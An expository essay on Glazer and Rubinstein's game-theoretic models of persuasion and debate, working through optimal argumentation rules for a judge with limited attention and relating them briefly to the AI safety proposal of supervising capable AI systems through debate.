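# Argumentation Rules and Truth-Finding: Glazer and Rubinstein's Persuasion Models and AI Debate

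## Debate as a way of getting information from interested parties

In game theory, a debate is a procedure by which a decision maker gets information from people who have it and want the decision to go their way. A court hearing is one example. The decision maker, or judge, knows less than the parties, cannot take their word for things, and rarely has time to hear or check everything they could tell her. But she can choose the rules by deciding who speaks and when, what counts as an argument, and who wins given the arguments made. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the judge, whom they call the listener, the best chance of reaching the right conclusion. Debate in their sense differs from bargaining and war, where the outcome depends heavily on the power of the rivals, and from conversation, where the parties share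 an interest. Since 2018, a version of this problem of choosing rules has come up in AI safety, where researchers want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### An employer with time for one call

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) introduces its model with the example of a worker who applies for a post and tells the employer about two earlier jobs. The employer has time to interview only one of the worker's two former bosses. In the simplest version, the worker did either well or badly in each job, and the employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both.

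Each job is an aspect, one of the separate facts on which the right decision depends. A state lists the values of all aspects, so there are four states: good-good, good-bad, bad-good and bad-bad. The worker knows the state and wants the post whatever it is. The employer knows only the probability of each state, which we take to be 1/4. When the worker argues alone, he is called a speaker, and the state is also called his type. If a rival for the post also knows the worker's record and wants the employer to reject the worker, both are called debaters.

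The rules matter because the employer has time for only one call. With time for two, the employer would have no problem to solve. Glazer and Rubinstein defend the limit to one in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* on the grounds that, in practice, arguments take up time and the judge's attention. Parties to a court case, for example, have to bring witnesses, and scientists may have to explain why a finding supports a hypothesis.

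A mistake is a state in which the rules lead to the wrong outcome. An employer who hires nobody makes one mistake, in the good-good state. If she always calls the first former employer and hires if the report is good, she also makes one mistake, in the good-bad state. When the outcome is random, a mistake counts as a fraction, so a worker who should not get the job but gets it half the time adds half a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein usually give all mistakes equal weight, though they concede that some feel worse than others, such as ruling against a side that every aspect supports.

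### Hard evidence and cheap talk

"Both of my old bosses were pleased with me" is cheap talk because the worker can say it freely whether or not it is true. A former employer's report is hard evidence, meaning a statement that a party can make only if it is true, or one that the judge can verify. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) define hard evidence in terms of states. Each state has a set of available statements, and making a statement proves that the true state is one where that statement is available. A good report on the first job proves only that the state is good-good or good-bad.

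Hard evidence can often prove a claim but not its opposite. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, give the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can prove he has the coin by showing it, but he cannot prove he lacks it, because he could have hidden it and nobody can search every hiding place.

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make. Suppose ten people will vote in an election and someone tells you, truthfully, that three named voters support candidate A. Glazer and Rubinstein observe that if the speaker is a friend with no stake in the matter, you would probably take the three as typical and expect A to win. The same statement is weak evidence if the speaker is set on persuading you that A will win, since he would have picked out three supporters whether or not most voters supported A. He has proved only that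 A has at least three of the ten votes.

Glazer and Rubinstein's models differ in how hard evidence reaches the judge. In the 2001 debate model, the debaters cannot lie, either because they fear exposure or because making an argument means producing the proof. In the 2004 model, the speaker may say anything, and the judge then checks one aspect. In the 2006 model, the speaker chooses which proof to present. All three differ from the older models of pure cheap talk, beginning with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's in 1982, where the judge can verify nothing.

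### Rules, games and mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein divide the rules of a debate into two kinds. A procedural rule sets who may argue, in what order, and with what kind of argument. A persuasion rule determines the outcome based on the arguments made.

An artificial variant of the hiring case shows how much the procedural rule can matter. The employer asks the worker and his rival each to name one of the two former employers. If they name the same one, she calls the first employer; if they name different ones, she calls the second. Her persuasion rule is to hire the worker if and only if the report is good. This creates a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses.

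Suppose that in the good-bad state the worker and the rival each write down a name at the same moment. The worker wants the names to match, because the employer then calls the first job, and the rival wants them to differ. Neither can safely settle on one name, because the other would exploit it. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing plans alone, each picks a name at random with equal chances. The value of a zero-sum game is the result that each side can guarantee itself against best play by the other, and here it is an even chance of the worker getting the post. The bad-good state works the same way, so the two states contribute half a mistake each, and the employer does no better than if she had hired nobody.

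If the worker names someone first and the rival answers, the rival can steer the call to a bad job whenever there is one in the record. He can do nothing when both jobs were good, so the employer makes no mistakes. If the rival has to go first, the worker steers the call to a good job whenever he has one, and the employer wrongly hires him in two of the four states. Both cases use one phone call and the same persuasion rule, so the difference comes from the order of speaking. The error-free result depends on a rival who knows the whole record and plays without error.

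The rules Γ induce a game between the debaters in each state ω, and *m*(Γ, ω) is the probability that the value of that game assigns to the wrong outcome. The best rules minimise the sum of *m*(Γ, ω) over all states. The judge is not a player in these games, because she fixes her response beforehand. The debaters know that response when they play.

That requires commitment, the judge's ability to bind herself to a persuasion rule before she hears the arguments. Suppose the employer promises to hire any worker who can produce one good report of his choice. Workers in three of the four states can do this, but she wants to hire in only one of those states, good-good. After seeing the report, she puts the chance that she wants to hire him at one third, and she would rather break the promise. A rule is credible if she would still want to follow it at that point.

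Commitment can greatly improve a judge's chance of learning the truth. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, describes an agent who has one of 1,000 types. Types 1 to 999 can each prove which type they are. Type 1,000 can prove nothing, and is twice as likely as any other single type. The judge picks a number and succeeds only if it equals the type, while the agent wants the number to be as high as possible. A judge who cannot commit will always answer silence with 1,000, her best guess, so every type stays silent and she succeeds with probability 2/1001. If she can commit to answering silence with zero, types 1 to 999 all prove their type and her chance of success rises to 999/1001. The gap is this large largely because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If her loss is instead the squared distance between her number and the type, commitment does not help her.

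### Why the judge cannot simply ask for the truth

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to rules that would produce it. Its usual model, as Bull and Watson lay it out, has a set of states, a set of outcomes and a description of what each party prefers in each state. The designer writes a game, and how the parties play it determines the outcome in each state. In most of this literature, what the parties want depends on the state, while the moves open to them stay the same. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the reverse is true of debate with hard evidence, where each debater wants the same thing in every state but what he can say varies.

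The reversal matters because it undermines the revelation principle, the field's standard shortcut. Instead of using a given set of rules, however intricate, the designer could ask each party for his private information and then do for him whatever he would have done under those rules. No party gains by lying, since a lie would only lead her to make worse choices for him. So she can confine her search to rules under which everyone reports truthfully, a far smaller set.

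The argument assumes that every party can send every report. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the principle survives if the reports open to someone depend on the truth about him. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their counterexample, which has three types and two outcomes. It translates easily into hiring, with candidates who all want the post:

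| Candidate | Can present himself as | The employer wants to |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | weak or middling | reject him |
| Middling | middling or strong | hire him |
| Strong | strong | hire him |

The employer gets exactly what she wants if she hires only candidates who present themselves as strong. The strong candidate does so honestly, the middling one overstates his case, and the weak one cannot pass for strong. She cannot get the same result from honest reports, because she would have to hire anyone who presents himself as middling, and the weak candidate would then do so. This problem arises because the weak candidate can pass for middling and the middling one for strong, but the weak one cannot pass for strong. Green and Laffont's "nested range condition" rules out this pattern, and where it holds, the revelation principle holds as well.

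A limit on how much the judge can check causes a similar problem. Bull and Watson call evidence normal when each type can make one presentation that proves everything his other possible presentations could prove. A worker who may hand over every document he owns meets this condition, but a worker with two good jobs does not if the judge can make only one phone call. A good report on the first job separates him from the bad-good worker, a good report on the second separates him from the good-bad worker, and no single call does both. Lipman explains that with normal evidence, the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which everyone tells the truth and hands over the fullest evidence he has. A judge limited to one call cannot ask for that much. Glazer and Rubinstein note that normality fails in their model, and they search for the best rules without the revelation principle.

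Strausz argues that the failure is less fundamental than it looks, because it comes from defining an outcome too narrowly. If the employer's decision covers both the hiring and the proof that the candidate must then present, she can invite honest cheap talk and answer "I am middling" with "you have the post, provided you can present yourself as strong". A weak candidate gains nothing by claiming to be middling, since he could not meet the condition. This restores truth-telling, but the proof demanded now depends on the candidate's earlier claim. Bull and Watson reach a related conclusion. When evidence is not normal, it is enough to consider three-stage procedures, in which the parties send messages to the official who enforces the outcome, receive messages back, and only then disclose their evidence. In both accounts, a judge facing limited evidence has to consider the order of the argument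 as well as its content.

### When the persuader writes the rules

Economists also use "persuasion" for a different problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The result is then incriminating with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and exactly half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty. This leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes she then convicts.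 She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She decides correctly in 70 percent of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

The prosecutor in this model decides what the judge will learn, but he must commit to that decision before he knows the truth, and he cannot hide the result. Glazer and Rubinstein let the judge choose the rules. Their speakers and debaters know the state from the start and may withhold whatever hurts their case. The best rules are those that minimize the judge's mistakes, regardless of what the parties want.

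### Debate between AI systems

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training AI systems through a similar kind of debate. Two systems argue over a question, a human decides which one wins, and the systems improve through self-play, as a program can learn Go by playing against itself. OpenAI hoped that when the systems disagreed about something too large for the human to follow, their argument would narrow to simpler and simpler disputes until it reached one the human could settle directly. A weak judge could then supervise far more capable systems. OpenAI could not guarantee that training would lead to optimal play or correct statements, and it acknowledged that people might judge poorly because of limited ability or bias. For the proposal to work, the debate procedure and the rule for picking a winner must tend to favor the truthful side even though the judge can take in only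 a small part of the case. Glazer and Rubinstein count the mistakes that particular rules produce, but they assume debaters who know everything relevant, make no strategic mistakes, and in the 2001 model cannot lie. It is unclear how much of what they found still holds when those assumptions are weakened.

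## Five facts, two arguments: which procedure makes the fewest mistakes

The hiring example had two aspects and one phone call. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein work with five aspects and two arguments, so one debater can answer the other. The judge chooses between two outcomes. Debater 1 always wants one and debater 2 always wants the other. Each aspect favors one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that at least three of the five favor. Both debaters know all five aspects, and the judge knows none.

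Each of the five aspects favors one debater or the other, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. All states count equally, as if a separate fair coin toss had decided each aspect. We can name a state by listing the aspects that favor debater 1. In state {1, 3, 5}, for example, aspects 1, 3 and 5 favor debater 1, aspects 2 and 4 favor debater 2, and debater 1 should win.

| Aspects favoring debater 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
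|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Debater who should win | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each debater should win in 16 of the 32 states. In 20 states the five facts split three to two, and most mistakes occur in these close states.

A debater's only move is to make an argument, which means showing the judge one aspect that favors him. If he has nothing to show when his turn comes, he loses. The judge can hear only two arguments in total. If she could hear three, she would ask debater 1 for three and let him win if he produced them, and she would never be wrong. If there were only three aspects, she could do the same with two arguments, so Glazer and Rubinstein found that case uninteresting and used five.

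Glazer and Rubinstein compare three ways of using the two arguments. In a one-speaker debate, debater 1 makes both. In a simultaneous debate, each debater makes one argument without knowing the other's. In a sequential debate, debater 1 makes one argument and debater 2 answers with another. For each procedure, they look for the persuasion rule that gives the fewest mistakes, assuming the judge can commit to it.

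### One speaker makes both arguments

With a single speaker, a persuasion rule is a list of acceptable pairs of aspects. Debater 1 wins if he can show both aspects in at least one pair on the list. The simplest list contains all ten pairs, so Debater 1 wins whenever he has at least two aspects. This rule makes ten mistakes, one for each state where he has exactly two aspects and should lose.

The judge can do better by accepting fewer pairs. Each pair on the list causes one mistake, in the state where debater 1 has those two aspects and nothing else. But if she accepts too few, debater 1 will lose in some states where he has three aspects and deserves to win. In an early version of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein arrange the aspects in a circle, with 5 next to 1, and have the judge accept only neighbors. The list then has five pairs and causes five mistakes, and debater 1 never loses wrongly,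 because any three places on a circle of five include two neighbors. If the aspects are in a line instead, 5 and 1 are no longer neighbors. This removes the mistake in state {1, 5} but adds one in {1, 3, 5}, so the total is still five.

The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires two aspects from the same group. The only pairs that qualify are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Any three aspects must include two from the same group, so debater 1 still wins whenever he should. The rule produces four mistakes, all in his favor.

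To see that no list does better, suppose a list gives four mistakes or fewer. It then has at most four pairs, since each pair causes a mistake. Four pairs have eight places, so at least one of the five aspects appears no more than once. Call it aspect 1, and suppose it appears only in the pair {1, 2}, which causes one mistake.

If the pair {3, 4} is on the list, debater 1 wins wrongly in state {3, 4}. If it is not, he loses wrongly in state {1, 3, 4}, because neither 3 nor 4 forms an acceptable pair with 1. Each of the pairs {3, 5} and {4, 5} forces a mistake in the same way, and these all fall in different states, so the total is at least four. If aspect 1 appears in no acceptable pair, the argument applies to all six pairs of the other aspects and gives at least six mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein extend this reasoning to show that the two-group rule is the only one that achieves four,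 apart from relabeling the aspects or swapping the speaker.

### Both debaters argue at once

In a simultaneous debate, the rule assigns a winner to each combination of arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein again arrange the aspects in a circle. Debater 2 wins if the aspect he shows is next to the one debater 1 shows, and otherwise debater 1 wins.

If debater 1 has three aspects in a row, such as 1, 2 and 3, he shows the middle one. Debater 2 has neither of its neighbors and loses, as he should. The same happens whenever debater 1 has four or five aspects. If debater 1 has only two aspects and they are not neighbors, such as 1 and 3, debater 2 shows 2, which is next to both, and wins. Debater 2 also wins when debater 1 has one aspect or none.

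That leaves ten states. In state {1, 2}, debater 2 has aspects 3, 4 and 5, and the winner depends on what the two happen to show:

| | Debater 2 shows 3 | Debater 2 shows 4 | Debater 2 shows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 shows 1 | debater 1 wins | debater 1 wins | debater 2 wins |
| Debater 1 shows 2 | debater 2 wins | debater 1 wins | debater 1 wins |

Aspect 4 is useless to debater 2, so he has to choose between 3 and 5. The debaters are now like the worker and his rival when both named an employer at once, so each wins half the time. Debater 1 should lose in this state, so his winning half the time adds half a mistake.

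State {1, 2, 4} leads to the same guessing game, though here debater 1 should win. Debater 2 has 3 and 5, which are both next to 4, so debater 1 will not show 4. Debater 1 again chooses between 1 and 2, and debater 2 between 3 and 5. There are five states of each kind, one for each rotation of the circle. Each of these ten states counts as half a mistake, for a total of five mistakes.

Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that simultaneous debate produces at least five mistakes. They take the ten possible arguments, five for each debater, and count how many of the other side's arguments each one beats. Each argument can face four opposing arguments, since the two debaters cannot both hold the same aspect. There are therefore 20 possible pairings, each with one winner, so the ten counts add up to 20. If an argument beats all four opposing arguments, the debater who makes it wins even when holding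 at most one other aspect, which alone produces five mistakes. We can therefore assume that no argument beats more than three.

The count starts at half a mistake in each of the 20 close states, or ten in total, and falls by whatever the rule saves. An argument that beats exactly two other arguments guarantees victory in one close state where the debater who holds it deserves to win, which saves half a mistake. An argument that beats three guarantees victory in three such states, but also in one where that debater should lose, so it saves one mistake on net. Arguments that beat one other or none save nothing. If every argument beats at least one other, the rule saves at most five mistakes, which leaves at least five.

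The published proof counts an argument that beats three opposing arguments as saving only half a mistake. It therefore misses a small gain from letting one argument beat nothing, and its figure of five mistakes is slightly too high. Suppose debater 2 wins with 3 or 4 against 1, with 1 or 4 against 2, with 1 or 2 against 3, with 2 or 3 against 4, and only with 4 against 5, so that his own aspect 5 never wins. States {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 5} become coin tosses. Debater 1 wrongly wins in {4, 5}, debater 2 wrongly wins in {1, 2, 5}, and every other state is decided correctly, for a total of four and a half mistakes. Rules with more than one argument that never wins do no better, because their guaranteed wins start to overlap in the same states. The correction does not change the ranking, since a single speaker with the best rule still gives only four mistakes.

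### One debater answers the other

In a sequential debate, debater 2 hears the opening argument before he chooses his own. Glazer and Rubinstein give an optimal rule, shown in the first two columns below. The third column lists the aspects debater 1 must have to win with each opening. He needs the aspect he shows and every aspect that would be a winning reply, since debater 2 will use one of those replies if he can.

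| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins only by showing | Debater 1 wins if he has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | {2, 3, 5} |
| 3 | 4 | {3, 4} |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | {2, 4, 5} |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | {1, 4, 5} |

Debater 1 can therefore win a state if his aspects include at least one of the five sets in the last column, so all 32 states are easy to check by hand.

With one aspect or none, debater 1 always loses, as he should. With two, he wins in {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which are both mistakes, and correctly loses in the other eight states. With three, he should always win. He wins in {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5} because they include {1, 2}, in {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} because they include {3, 4}, and in {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5} because they are in the table. He mistakenly loses in {1, 3, 5} whichever aspect he raises, because debater 2 answers 1 with 2, and answers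 either 3 or 5 with 4. With four aspects he is missing only one, so he has all of {1, 2} or all of {3, 4} and wins. With five he has both pairs and also wins.

The judge makes three mistakes, two in favor of debater 1 and one in favor of debater 2. The judge is wrong in about 9 percent of all states and 15 percent of the close ones.

The opening with aspect 5 shows where the improvement comes from. Debater 1 has proved one aspect, and the judge will see at most one more. But if debater 2 fails to answer with 1 or 4, the judge can infer that both favor debater 1, because debater 2 would have shown either one if he could. One argument and a failed reply therefore settle three aspects, while a single speaker with two arguments can prove only two. In *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, a set of seminar slides on the model, Blanchenay (2010) says that arguing in sequence makes it easier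 for the debater who is right to "corner" his opponent. When both sides argue at once, debater 2 may fail to give the winning reply because he guessed wrong about what he had to answer.

Taking turns does not help if the judge accepts the wrong replies. In a later expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a sequential rule under which debater 2 must answer argument 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. If debater 1 shows 5, debater 2 wins. Debater 1 can then win with {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} or {4, 5}. A single speaker could use the same pairs when the aspects stood in a line, and this rule leads to the same five mistakes.

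No sequential rule can get the number of mistakes down to two. A perfect rule would let debater 1 win with each of the ten sets of three aspects and with nothing smaller. But he has only five openings, and each gives him at most one winning set. If one of those sets contained a single aspect, he would win with that aspect alone or with it and any one other, which is already five mistakes. So under a rule with only two mistakes, every winning set must have at least two aspects, and each winning pair adds one mistake.

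Pairs are still useful to the judge because each pair lies inside three of the ten sets of three, while a winning set of three covers only itself. The table below shows the number of mistakes by how many of the five openings lead to winning pairs.

| Winning pairs | Wrong wins for debater 1 | Sets of three he can win with, at most | Wrong losses, at least | Mistakes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
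| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The minimum is therefore three. It is also three if debater 2 speaks first, since the debaters' positions are otherwise the same.

The optimal rule is not unique. Suppose debater 2 must answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3 or 5, 3 with 1 or 5, 4 with 3, and 5 with 4. The winning sets for debater 1 are then {1, 2}, {2, 3, 5}, {1, 3, 5}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. Every set of three aspects contains at least one of these, so he never loses wrongly. He wins wrongly in {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}, so this rule also makes three mistakes, but here all three favor him.

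Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one pair of arguments where neither is a winning reply to the other, even though all five aspects are equally informative. In their table, arguments 1 and 3 are such a pair.

### What the ranking depends on

With five aspects and two arguments, the judge makes the fewest mistakes when one debater answers the other, more with a single speaker, and the most when both debaters argue at once. Glazer and Rubinstein chose this example to show that good debate rules can be subtle, and they say they are not offering a general theory.

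The answer also depends on which procedures are compared. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a mixed procedure in which debater 1 makes the first argument, and that argument determines which debater makes the second. This procedure also makes at least three mistakes. Letting the opponent reply therefore reduces mistakes considerably, but making the reply depend on the first argument does not reduce them further.

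Equal weights also matter. If aspect 1 outweighed the other four combined, the judge could ask debater 1 to show it and would never be wrong. If the aspects tended to favor the same debater, close states would be rarer, so the best rules for one speaker and for sequential debate, which go wrong only in close states, would make fewer mistakes. If the judge minded one kind of mistake more than the other, she would no longer be indifferent between the two sequential rules above. An employer who would much rather hire a weak candidate than miss a strong one should prefer the second rule, with the candidate as debater 1.

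The most restrictive assumption is that debaters can show only aspects in their own favor. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that if debater 1 may also concede an aspect, by truthfully showing that it favors his opponent, the judge can avoid all mistakes. The aspects are again arranged in a circle in ascending order, with 1 following 5. If debater 1 shows that an aspect favors him, debater 2 must show one of the next two. If debater 1 concedes an aspect, debater 2 must show the one just before it or one of the next two. If debater 2 cannot do so, he loses.

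If debater 1 has aspects 1, 2 and 3, he shows 1. Debater 2 would need 2 or 3 to answer, and has neither. If debater 1 instead has 1, 2 and 4, which are not all in a row, he concedes 5. Debater 2 would then need 1, 2 or 4, and has none of them. Debater 1 has ten possible openings, five ordinary arguments and five concessions, and each of the ten sets of three aspects has its own winning opening. He can never win with fewer than three aspects. The judge still hears only two statements, and neither debater can lie. Giving debater 1 more ways to open the debate removes all three mistakes. Allowing claims that may be false but that an opponent can refute has a similar effect.

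### More aspects and more arguments

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of aspects, and the later results are less complete. Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, extend the one-speaker debate to *n* aspects and *k* arguments, with *k* less than half of *n*. The speaker should still win if a majority of the aspects favor him. They focus on rules that a judge could easily state in words.

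The easiest procedure is to accept any *k* arguments. The speaker then never loses when he should win, but he wins in every state where at least *k* aspects, but not a majority, support him. With 21 aspects and three arguments, this includes nearly every state in which he should lose, so the judge is wrong in almost half of all states. Even with ten arguments, one short of a majority, she is wrong in about 17 percent of states.

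She could instead name a set of aspects and require the speaker to show all of them. Chevaleyre and Maudet prove that when *n* is odd, this works best if the set contains just one aspect, even if there is time to show more. Each additional aspect makes her reject more speakers who should lose, but it also makes her reject more who should win, and the second effect is larger. The rule is poor even with one aspect. With about 20 aspects in total, its error rate is then around 40 percent, and it climbs toward 50 percent as the set grows.

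Some rules fall between these extremes and accept several different sets of *k* aspects. Chevaleyre and Maudet wrote down a formula for the number of mistakes but could not get useful bounds from it, so they generated rules at random and measured the results for 21 aspects. The best number of arguments to require rose with the number of acceptable sets, from two for ten sets to four for a hundred and nine for 100,000. With 100,000 sets, the error rate was about 8 percent, but the judge needs a very long list and has to hear nearly half the evidence.

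They also tried dividing the aspects into groups and requiring three arguments from the same group, which generalizes the best one-speaker rule for five aspects. These are the lowest error rates they found for 21 aspects:

| Number of groups | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 7 (three aspects in each) | 21% |

With seven groups, the speaker must show all three aspects of some group. The judge hears one-seventh of the evidence and is wrong about one time in five, compared with one time in eight under the best rule for two arguments out of five. The experiments were limited and the groupings were random, so a better rule may well exist. Chevaleyre and Maudet leave sequential debate to future work, so we can't learn from their results whether an opponent's reply remains as valuable with 21 aspects as it is with five.

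*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers longer debates, in which debaters present independent pieces of evidence over many rounds. If each debater shows his strongest evidence first, the judge can end the debate once the remaining rounds could no longer change the winner.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, set up a much more general version of simultaneous debate. There may be any number of arguments, some states may be more likely than others, and some mistakes may be worse for the judge than others. For every pair of arguments, the judge announces each side's probability of winning. Longer debates also fit the model if a single "argument" stands for a debater's full plan of what to say in each situation, though the number of such plans can become enormous.

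Heckett and Conitzer show that a computer can calculate the error of any given rule in a reasonable time. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is much harder. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows. The hand calculations that settle the case of five aspects are not practical for much larger cases.

Their more encouraging results concern debates where one side has far more evidence. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. She asks two economists with opposite views for four historical cases each. Of the 40 relevant cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but she does not know which side has the 32. Both economists can easily find four, so she learns nothing from the fact that each did.

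She can learn more by testing how many selections of four cases each economist can make. The side with 32 cases can make 35,960, while the side with 8 can make only 70. Suppose she announces a random ranking of all possible selections and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Each economist then submits his highest-ranked selection. The winning selection is equally likely to be any of the 36,030 available to the two of them, so the wrong side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2 percent. The ranking has nothing to do with wages. The rule works because the side with more evidence is more likely to be able to meet an arbitrary demand. In practice the rule would be unwieldy, since her list of 200 historical periods allows nearly 65 million selections.

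The ranking works even if neither economist knows what the other can show. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options, and Heckett and Conitzer construct an example in which no rule can improve on that rate. If the economists know each other's options, the judge can do better. She highlights a random subset of the selections, small enough that only a few of the weaker side's selections are highlighted. A highlighted selection always beats one that is not highlighted, and she tosses a coin in advance to decide which of any two highlighted selections wins. Suppose the weaker side has three highlighted selections and the stronger side has about 1,500. Each of the stronger side's highlighted selections has a one-in-eight chance of beating all three, so the stronger side almost certainly has one that does. With such rules, the error falls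 faster than one divided by any fixed power of the ratio.

None of this helps much when the two sides are nearly even, as they are in most of the 32 states of the five-aspect model. If each debater showed one aspect and the judge chose whoever showed the higher-ranked one, the debater with the top-ranked aspect would win, and the judge would make ten mistakes.

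## Why equally good arguments can carry unequal weight

Under the best sequential rule for five aspects, debater 2 can answer aspect 1 with aspect 2 but not with aspect 3, although aspects 2 and 3 are equally informative. A simpler model with only one speaker shows how this kind of unequal treatment can help the judge.

### Ranking signals of the same quality

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, found that limiting an informed party's freedom to choose which facts to disclose can make disclosure more informative. Glazer and Rubinstein describe one version of the model. The truth is equally likely to be high or low. The speaker sees several signals, each of which matches the truth with the same probability, greater than one half. He wants the judge to believe that the truth is high. He can show her only one signal, and he cannot fake it.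 The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order. If the speaker shows the third signal, the judge infers that the first two were low.

Suppose two signals are each right with probability 3/4. If the judge treats them alike, the speaker shows her a high signal whenever he has one. He has at least one with probability 15/16 when the truth is high, and with probability 7/16 when it is low. Seeing a high signal therefore raises the judge's probability that the truth is high from 1/2 to 15/22, or about 68 percent.

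If the listener ranks signal 1 above signal 2, the speaker shows signal 1 whenever it is high, and her probability rises to 75 percent. He shows signal 2 only when it is high and signal 1 is low. These signals cancel out, so her probability stays at 50 percent. If both signals are low, it drops to 10 percent with or without the ranking. Ranking helps because she can tell the case where only signal 2 is high from the cases where signal 1 is high.

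With three signals, a high signal can even count against the speaker. If he shows signal 3, he reveals that the first two were low, and the judge's probability falls to 25 percent. He shows it anyway, because if he showed no high signal, her probability would fall to 1/28, or less than 4 percent.

We can compare the rules by the average probability that the judge ends up giving to the wrong answer. Without any signals, this would be 50 percent.

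| How the judge treats the signals | Two signals | Three signals |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| In a fixed order | 33.8% | 33.1% |

If the judge treats all signals alike, a third signal makes her worse off, since it gives the speaker another chance to find something favorable. She would do slightly better, at 37.5 percent, by naming one signal herself and making him reveal it. If she ranks the signals, the third one helps her. Any ranking works equally well, but the speaker must know it before he chooses what to show.

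### The debate consistency principle

It seems natural that if one argument is stronger than another, it should stay stronger whichever comes first. Glazer and Rubinstein call a version of this idea the debate consistency principle. If argument x wins as an opening against the reply y, then y should not also win as an opening against the reply x. In their expository note, they also rule out the opposite case, where the reply wins in both orders, so exactly one of any two arguments must be a winning reply to the other.

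Every optimal rule for the five-aspect debate breaks this principle, even in its weaker form. Five aspects make ten pairs, and the principle requires at least one winning reply within each pair, so a rule that obeys it needs at least ten winning replies. But each winning reply to an opening adds another aspect that must favor debater 1 for that opening to win.

A rule with only three mistakes can't have that many winning replies. As the count in the previous section implies, two or three of its openings must let debater 1 win with two aspects, and each of these has one winning reply. The remaining openings must let him win with three aspects, so each has two winning replies. The total is eight if two openings have one winning reply each, and seven if three do. At least two of the ten pairs therefore have no winning reply in either order.

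In Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rule, these pairs are 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 3 and 5. The rule also breaks the stricter version of the principle in the other direction, because 4 and 5 are each a winning reply to the other.

Requiring consistency raises the minimum number of mistakes in a sequential debate from three to five. Suppose the aspects are in a circle and debater 2 must answer with one of the two aspects that follow debater 1's. This rule obeys both versions of the principle. Debater 1 can win only if he has three aspects in a row, so he wrongly loses in the five states where he has three that are not all in a row. Checking the possible combinations of openings and replies shows that no consistent rule makes fewer mistakes. The best consistent sequential debate is therefore worse than the best one-speaker debate, which makes four.

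The apparent contradiction disappears once we consider what debater 2 failed to say. Suppose debater 1 opens with 1 and debater 2 answers with 3. Debater 2 could have won by showing 2, so aspect 2 must not favor him. The judge now knows that aspects 1 and 2 favor debater 1 and aspect 3 favors debater 2. Debater 1 should win in three of the four states that fit these facts. If debater 1 instead opens with 3 and debater 2 answers with 1, the answer reveals that aspect 4 does not favor debater 2, because 4 is the only winning reply to 3. Debater 1 is again ahead by two aspects to one, and in both cases he wins because of an aspect that neither debater showed.

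This inference depends on debater 2 knowing which replies win. If he thought arguments 2 and 3 were equally good answers to argument 1, he might show argument 3 even though he had both, and the judge would learn nothing about argument 2.

### Which reply people prefer

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already find some replies more convincing than others for reasons unrelated to their content. They tested this by asking students at Tel Aviv University short questions in Hebrew. In one, the student is arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present evidence from only one of these cities.

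Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When a second group of 62 students had to respond to evidence about Amsterdam instead, 78 percent chose Brussels.

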